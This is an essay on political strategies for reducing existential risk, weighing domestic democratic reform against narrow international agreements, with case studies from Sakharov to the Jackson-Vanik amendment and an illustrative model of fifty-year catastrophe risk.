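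In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons argue that nobody knows which political system minimizes existential risk. They look instead at how well democracies make informed, rational and long-term decisions, and find three weaknesses. Voters have little reason to study complex dangers, since a single vote almost never changes the result. They have equally little reason to correct beliefs that they enjoy or that their friends share. Politicians gain more from benefits that arrive before the next election than from preventing a disaster decades away.

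Defenders of democracy sometimes reply with Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows how a crowd can be wiser than its members. If 10,001 people vote independently and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but this drops to about 2% if each person's chance is 49%. Porter and Gibbons suspect that most voters have less than a 50% chance of being right on subjects such as existential risk. They also doubt that reforms such as having an official speak for future generations would do enough, because voters would still be poorly informed.

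The philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. He thought they would insist on equal political rights. Porter and Gibbons answer that such people would also want to survive, so they would have reason to allow experiments with other systems, such as legislatures chosen by lot or rules that give informed citizens more influence.

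This does little to justify existing dictatorships. They have in mind systems that would protect freedom of conscience and other liberties, and they don't deny that today's democracies outperform today's authoritarian regimes, though they suspect that liberal institutions contribute more to this than elections do. Their test also leaves out one of democracy's main advantages, which is that voters can remove a reckless leader without a war even if they don't understand the details of his policies.

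It may be more useful to assess the features of liberal democracy one at a time, as some longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) do. A free press can expose a laboratory accident, but free publication can spread instructions for making a pathogen. Competitive elections make it easier to remove a would-be tyrant. Making leaders more responsive to voters reduces the risk of war only if voters are more cautious than leaders. On this view, an agreement that helps a ruler jail journalists could increase the danger from pandemics, regardless of its effect on elections.

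### Narrow agreements and broad partnerships

The 1963 test ban was a narrow technical agreement that limited one activity and left the two superpowers free to oppose each other on everything else. A broad political partnership, which might include regular summits, trade favours, security help and support in international bodies, gives a ruler more prestige and resources than a narrow agreement does. It also gives his partners more to lose by criticising him. If they also vote with him at the United Nations, they help him weaken international rules directly.

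Narrow agreements largely avoid these costs, but they can still provide tools for repression. During the pandemic, China used phone apps that gave each person a colour code, and a red code meant quarantine. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou gave red codes to more than 1,300 people with money in failing rural banks, many of whom had planned to protest. An agreement to share software for tracing infections could help a government suppress dissent, while sharing vaccines or laboratory safety methods would carry much less risk.

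An agreement on a single subject can also create dangerous powers. The draft treaty on superintelligence deals only with AI, but it would let members use force as a last resort. Caplan's worry applies more to this treaty than to a loose partnership that covers many subjects but has no means of enforcement. Negotiators could limit inspectors to a few specific questions, make the treaty expire unless members renew it, and let governments withdraw. Each safeguard would make a lasting tyranny less likely, but easy withdrawal would also help a government that wanted to build the AI the treaty forbids.

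## Should domestic politics be reformed first?

Narrow agreements reduce one danger at a time and leave the same people in power. Supporters of reforming domestic politics first would rather improve governments, because a better government might handle every danger better. Citizens of a democracy can pursue this at home by ordinary political means, but outsiders who want to change another country's regime have to work against a government that can expel them and arrest anyone who helps them.

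### Leigh's case against populism

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian member of parliament, summarizes his 2021 book in the Lowy Institute's *What's the worst that could happen?*. He compares Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century to playing Russian roulette once every hundred years. At those odds, humanity's chance of lasting ten centuries is (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%.

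Leigh thinks governments have to do most of the work of lowering these odds, and that populists are badly suited to it. His reasons, quoted in a review in Inside Story, are that dealing with long-term threats takes strong science, effective institutions, engagement with other countries and a spirit of cooperation, and that populists win support by attacking all four. Leigh counts five times as many populist leaders in office as in 1990. He blames Donald Trump for raising two risks by leaving the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris Agreement.

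The best feature of this argument is that it applies to several risks at once. A government that listens to scientists might do better on both missiles and pandemics, whereas a missile treaty does nothing about pandemics. But the measured effects of populism on data and climate policy are moderate, and nobody has measured its effect on the chance of a catastrophe. Leigh also predicted that an agreement on AI safety would "likely prove impossible" with populists in charge. Trump and Xi Jinping have since agreed on a warning channel, but it is too limited to prove him wrong.

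His remedies include good jobs in places that technology has hurt, better access to education, and changes to elections. In a review for the Independent Institute, the economist Christopher Coyne lists compulsory voting, weekend polling days, independent bodies to draw electoral districts, and ballots on which voters rank the candidates. Coyne asks what happens if people vote under the new rules and still choose populists. Brazil has compulsory voting and holds its elections on Sundays, yet it elected Jair Bolsonaro in 2018, which suggests that voters might do so.

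Rules that limit what a populist can do with a minority of the votes may be more useful than rules meant to stop him from winning. The Lockwoods' study found no significant damage to climate policy under proportional representation, where right-wing populists usually have to share power. The United States would struggle to adopt proportional representation, because the politicians who would have to vote for it won their seats under the present system. A simpler reform, choosing the president by popular vote, would have kept Trump out in 2016 but not in 2024.

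The reviewer in Inside Story finds these measures sensible but far too small for the dangers Leigh describes, and notes that most of them are for the United States. They would do nothing about China or Russia. Still, most are worth having for other reasons, and a democracy can adopt them without a foreign government's agreement.

### Sakharov and the closed state

Andrei Sakharov helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb before he became a dissident. When he won the Nobel Peace Prize, the Soviet government refused to let him travel to Oslo, so his wife read his lecture, *Peace, Progress, Human Rights*. In it, Sakharov (1975) called disarmament and international security "inconceivable without an open society".

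Sakharov argued that countries will not disarm unless they trust one another, and that they can't trust a state whose citizens may not publish, travel or argue with officials. He thought an informed public can restrain its leaders and notice when research is going wrong, but secretive officials can make the same research dangerous. He also thought that democracies which cooperated out of fear of a totalitarian neighbour would only postpone a conflict and make it worse. He compared this to the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia.

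The secret Soviet biological weapons programme supports Sakharov's argument, since no Soviet newspaper could have exposed it and no opposition politician could have asked about it. But the 1963 test ban worked between an open society and a closed one because each side could check the other's compliance from outside. By his own account, Sakharov had urged Soviet officials to accept such a ban.

He wanted the democracies to keep negotiating while the Soviet Union was still unfree. The lecture calls for inspection by international groups, a ban on missiles with several warheads, and disarmament in two stages. Each side would first give up any advantage it had in a particular region or type of weapon, and then all sides would cut their arms in proportion. He wanted freedom of information and movement to advance alongside arms control from the beginning.

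For this reason Sakharov welcomed the Helsinki agreement of 1975, in which the Soviet Union, the United States and 33 other states made promises about both security and human rights. But he complained that nothing had improved in the months since. 300,000 Soviet Germans wanted to move to West Germany, he said, and at the permitted rate of 5,000 a year this would take sixty years. In 1976 a group in Moscow began to report on whether the government was keeping its Helsinki promises. The agreement let the group cite commitments the Soviet Union had signed, but it did not protect the members, most of whom the authorities jailed or exiled.

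### Removing a regime by force

In *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), Monten and Downes examined 70 twentieth-century cases in which one state removed another's leader. Their summary, International Security's *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, reports that the target countries became little more democratic on average than similar countries that nobody had invaded or subverted. Democracies were no better at spreading democracy this way than autocracies.

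Interventions that removed only the leader were the least likely to produce democracy. The rulers who came to power after American-backed coups in Iran in 1953 and Chile in 1973 had little reason to hold elections they might lose. Interveners did better when they built new institutions, but only in countries that were already fairly rich, had few ethnic divisions or had been democratic before. West Germany and Japan after 1945 were industrial economies with fairly homogeneous populations. Iraq had neither advantage, and nearly a decade after the invasion it was barely more democratic than before. The war there led to about 4,500 American military deaths and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilian deaths, and cost over $4.5 trillion, according to International Security. The weak, poor states that are easiest to overthrow are also the least likely to become democracies afterwards.

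A possible objection is that interveners simply choose difficult countries. Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, explains how Monten and Downes dealt with this. Across all their data, interventions that built institutions were strongly and positively linked with democracy. When they compared each target only with countries in similar circumstances, the link became too weak to rely on. Peceny thinks they were right to prefer the second comparison, but objects that their definition leaves out cases in which outside pressure may have helped without toppling anyone, such as El Salvador in the 1980s. It also leaves out failed attempts, and including them would make the record look worse.

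A new democracy would also have to cooperate, but Downes and O'Rourke found in *You Can't Always Get What You Want* that imposed regime change damages relations between the intervening country and its target more often than it improves them. According to Downes's essay *Regime Change Doesn't Work* (Bunk), more than 40% of target states have a civil war within ten years. Some would probably have had one anyway, but even a modest extra chance of civil war would be alarming in a country with nuclear weapons.

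Nobody can invade Russia or China without risking the catastrophe that the policy is meant to prevent. Threatening weaker governments also has a drawback, because a ruler who expects outsiders to remove him whatever he does has good reason to keep his weapons. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels to overthrow him. North Korea's foreign ministry said at the time that the West had tricked Libya into disarming.

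### Aid and trade pressure

Governments can also promote democracy peacefully by funding election monitors, independent newspapers, legal training and civic groups. Steven Finkel, Aníbal Pérez-Liñán and Mitchell Seligson studied American aid of this kind from 1990 to 2003 and found that it raised democracy scores in the countries that received it, though the sums and the typical gains were small. Their result comes from countries that accepted the aid, and other governments restrict or block it. Russia expelled the American aid agency, USAID, in 2012, and China put foreign civic groups under police supervision in 2017. The strategy can also fail because of politics in the donor country, as when the United States shut USAID down in 2025.

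A government can apply trade pressure without the other government's permission. In 1972 the Soviet Union imposed a heavy tax on educated people who wanted to emigrate, and most of those affected were Jews. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed denying normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. Sakharov wrote an open letter urging Congress to agree. The proposal, known as the Jackson-Vanik amendment, became part of the Trade Act of 1974.

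The threat seems to have worked better than the law. Moscow stopped collecting the tax in 1973, while Congress was still debating, and about 35,000 Jews left that year, more than in any earlier year. In October 1974 Jackson announced that the Soviet Union had given way and that he expected 60,000 people a year to leave. Soviet leaders denied promising this. Congress also put a tight limit on credits, so Moscow had less to gain by complying. In January 1975 Moscow cancelled its trade agreement with the United States. Jewish emigration fell to about 13,000 that year.

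Emigration then rose to about 51,000 in 1979, when the two governments signed a new arms treaty, and dropped below 1,000 by the mid-1980s, when relations were poor. The amendment was in force throughout, so it can't explain these swings by itself. Its defenders can reply that the Soviet Union let more people go in 1979 partly because it hoped for a waiver.

The Jackson-Vanik amendment is a hopeful precedent only for modest aims. Congress used it to seek one measurable change, freer emigration, which Soviet leaders could allow without losing power, and for a time they did. Tariffs would hardly have persuaded the Communist Party to hold free elections. Congress also tied emigration to trade rather than arms control, so negotiators could keep working to limit missiles.

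### Why hawks find treaties easier to sell

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) show in *The Ratification Premium* why electing more peaceable leaders may add fewer arms treaties than expected. In the United States a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and the president knows more than most of them about whether the other side will keep it. A dove, who wants lower military spending anyway, might sign even a risky treaty. A hawk would not, so a hawk's signature is better evidence to senators that the other side will keep the treaty.

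A calculation with invented numbers shows the size of the difference. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 60% chance that a treaty is safe. A hawkish president would sign 80% of safe treaties and 10% of unsafe ones. After seeing the hawk sign, the senator should put the chance that the treaty is safe at

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.92.

If a dovish president would sign every safe treaty and 80% of unsafe ones, the senator should raise the estimate only to 0.65.

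Doves can still win the vote, but they have to concede more. In the model, a dovish president seeks the endorsement of a senator who is an expert on defence and more hawkish than most, and offers something in return, usually higher military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. The endorsement reassures other senators even if they know about the deal, because an expert who thought the treaty dangerous would have demanded much more.

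Kreps and colleagues compared two pairs of treaties. Richard Nixon promised a new submarine and a new bomber when he sought approval for the missile agreements of 1972, but his administration wanted both anyway. The Senate approved each agreement by 88 votes to 2. Jimmy Carter had a much harder time winning approval for SALT II, which he signed in 1979. Senator Sam Nunn wanted military spending to rise by 4% to 5% a year after inflation. Carter had asked for 3% and raised his request to about 4%, but two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and he gave up on ratification.

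The second pair is similar. George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia contained no inspection system of its own, yet no senator voted against it. Barack Obama's New START contained one, and he had to promise $85 billion over ten years to modernize nuclear weapons before the Senate approved the treaty by 71 to 26. Four treaties can't settle the matter, because world events and growing party hostility also made the doves' task harder. Democratic presidents have won ratification about as often as Republicans since 1945, but they have had to concede more to get it. When the concession is extra spending on weapons, it can offset part of the treaty's reductions.

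A hawk's credibility helps only if he wants an agreement. In the model, a president who will not make even the smallest cut the other side would accept gets no treaty, and Trump let New START expire. But when a nationalist leader wants a deal, opponents who insist on waiting for a less hawkish successor may lose the leader best able to get it through the Senate.

In autocracies, doves may be better placed than hawks to make peace. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that a dictator doesn't have to convince voters that peace is wise. The generals or party elders who could remove him know enough about foreign affairs to judge for themselves, so a hawkish reputation gains him little. His willingness to compromise matters more, and foreign leaders will prefer to deal with a dove. Goldfien finds this pattern in Reagan's dealings with Gorbachev and in the peace between Menachem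 Begin's Israel and Anwar Sadat's Egypt. Because he chose cases in which rivals made peace, they show that this can happen but not how often it does.

If Goldfien is right, democracy in a rival state could make it harder for its dovish leader to reach an agreement, because the leader would have to win over a suspicious public. Boris Yeltsin faced this problem when Russia's elected parliament delayed START II. Outsiders may gain more from a change of leader within an autocracy than from a change of political system, but they can rarely bring about either.

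### A fifty-year comparison

Reform takes time, and the danger continues while it is under way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 0.5% without an agreement, 0.4% with a shallow agreement that governments can reach now, and 0.2% with a deep agreement that is possible only after reform. Reform takes 20 years and has a 30% chance of leading to the deep agreement, for example because there is a 50% chance of political change and a 60% chance that the new government then agrees.

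Under reform first, the world faces the full risk for 20 years. It then faces the low risk for 30 years if reform succeeds and the full risk if it fails. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years is

1 − 0.995²⁰ × (0.3 × 0.998³⁰ + 0.7 × 0.995³⁰) ≈ 20.0%.

| Strategy | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|
| Neither reform nor agreement | 22.2% |
| Reform first | 20.0% |
| Shallow agreement alone | 18.2% |
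| Shallow agreement now, and reform as well | 16.6% |

The shallow agreement wins, although it removes only a fifth of the yearly risk, because it starts at once and doesn't depend on a 30% chance. Reform first would beat it only if reform had more than about a 54% chance of success. That figure depends heavily on the other assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Chance of success at which reform first equals the shallow agreement alone |
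|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| Change takes 4 years, as after an election | 35% |
| Reform takes 10 years | 40% |
| Reform takes 30 years | 83% |
| Deep agreement cuts the yearly risk to 0.1% | 40% |
| Shallow agreement cuts it only to 0.45% | 27% |
| The comparison covers 100 years | 39% |

If reform takes more than about 33 years, reforming first is the worse strategy over a 50-year period, even if reform is certain to succeed. Orbán's opponents needed 16 years to beat him in Hungary, which still held elections the opposition could win. China's Communist Party has ruled since 1949.

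Leigh's case is strongest in the row where the shallow agreement cuts the risk only to 0.45%. The cut could be that small if the 0.5% covers all catastrophic risks together, since a treaty on one of them may lower the total only slightly, while a better government could lower several. In this row, with the original 30% chance of success, reforming first does slightly better than the agreement alone (20.0% against 20.2%). Doing both is still clearly best, at 18.3%.

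An agreement might make reform less likely, for instance by giving a dictator prestige. With the original numbers, this risk could never justify refusing the agreement, because signing is better than pursuing reform first even if it destroys every chance of reform. But when reform is already close, with an 80% chance of happening without the agreement, signing is a mistake if it lowers that chance below about 37%.

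A bad agreement can also raise the risk. If one side becomes less vigilant while the other secretly cheats, and this raises the yearly risk to 0.6%, the total risk over 50 years is 26.0%, which is higher than with no agreement. Reckless attempts at reform can also backfire. If trying to overthrow a government raises the yearly risk to 0.7% for 20 years, the 50-year total for reforming first is 23.1%, which is higher than if nothing were done.

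Two of the model's assumptions favor reform. It rules out a deep agreement with an unreformed government, although Gorbachev accepted the INF Treaty while the Soviet Union was still a one-party state. It also assumes that a reformed government stays reformed, but the United States has joined and left the Paris Agreement twice, so a good government may lower risk for only a few years.

### When the strategies compete

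Citizens who want to repair their own democracy rarely have to choose between domestic reform and international agreements. Different people redraw electoral districts and negotiate about missiles, so a country can do both in the same year. Leigh recommends both changes to elections and international measures, such as a promise by every nuclear power not to use nuclear weapons first.

An American treaty usually needs votes from both parties, and senators may be less willing to support one from a president who calls their party a danger to humanity. Compulsory voting will also be harder to pass if reformers present it as a way to weaken one party.

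When foreign governments are negotiating with an elected populist, it may make sense to delay the hardest part if an election is a year away and the likely winner wants a stronger agreement. They do not need to delay the parts that are already possible, unless agreeing to them now would make the stronger deal harder to reach. They also need a plan in case voters later return the populist to office.

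The strategies compete most directly when outsiders try to bring down the government they are negotiating with. That government will see inspectors as spies and value secret weapons more. This is one reason Elbridge Colby's assurance that Washington did not seek regime change in China could be useful, if Beijing believed it. The United States can give that assurance and still criticize arrests, shelter dissidents and broadcast news in Chinese, because those activities annoy Beijing without threatening to overthrow it.

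The strategies also compete when an agreement gives a ruler money or surveillance equipment that he can use against reformers, though negotiators can often offer him something else.

Some conditions help with both catching cheating and domestic reform. If a government lets its scientists report laboratory accidents and its doctors speak about new diseases, cheating becomes easier to catch, and citizens gain a little of the freedom that Sakharov wanted. The government doesn't have to hold an election it might lose. Some rulers will refuse even this, but outsiders can state the demand precisely and check whether a ruler has met it, which they can't do with a general demand to become a democracy.
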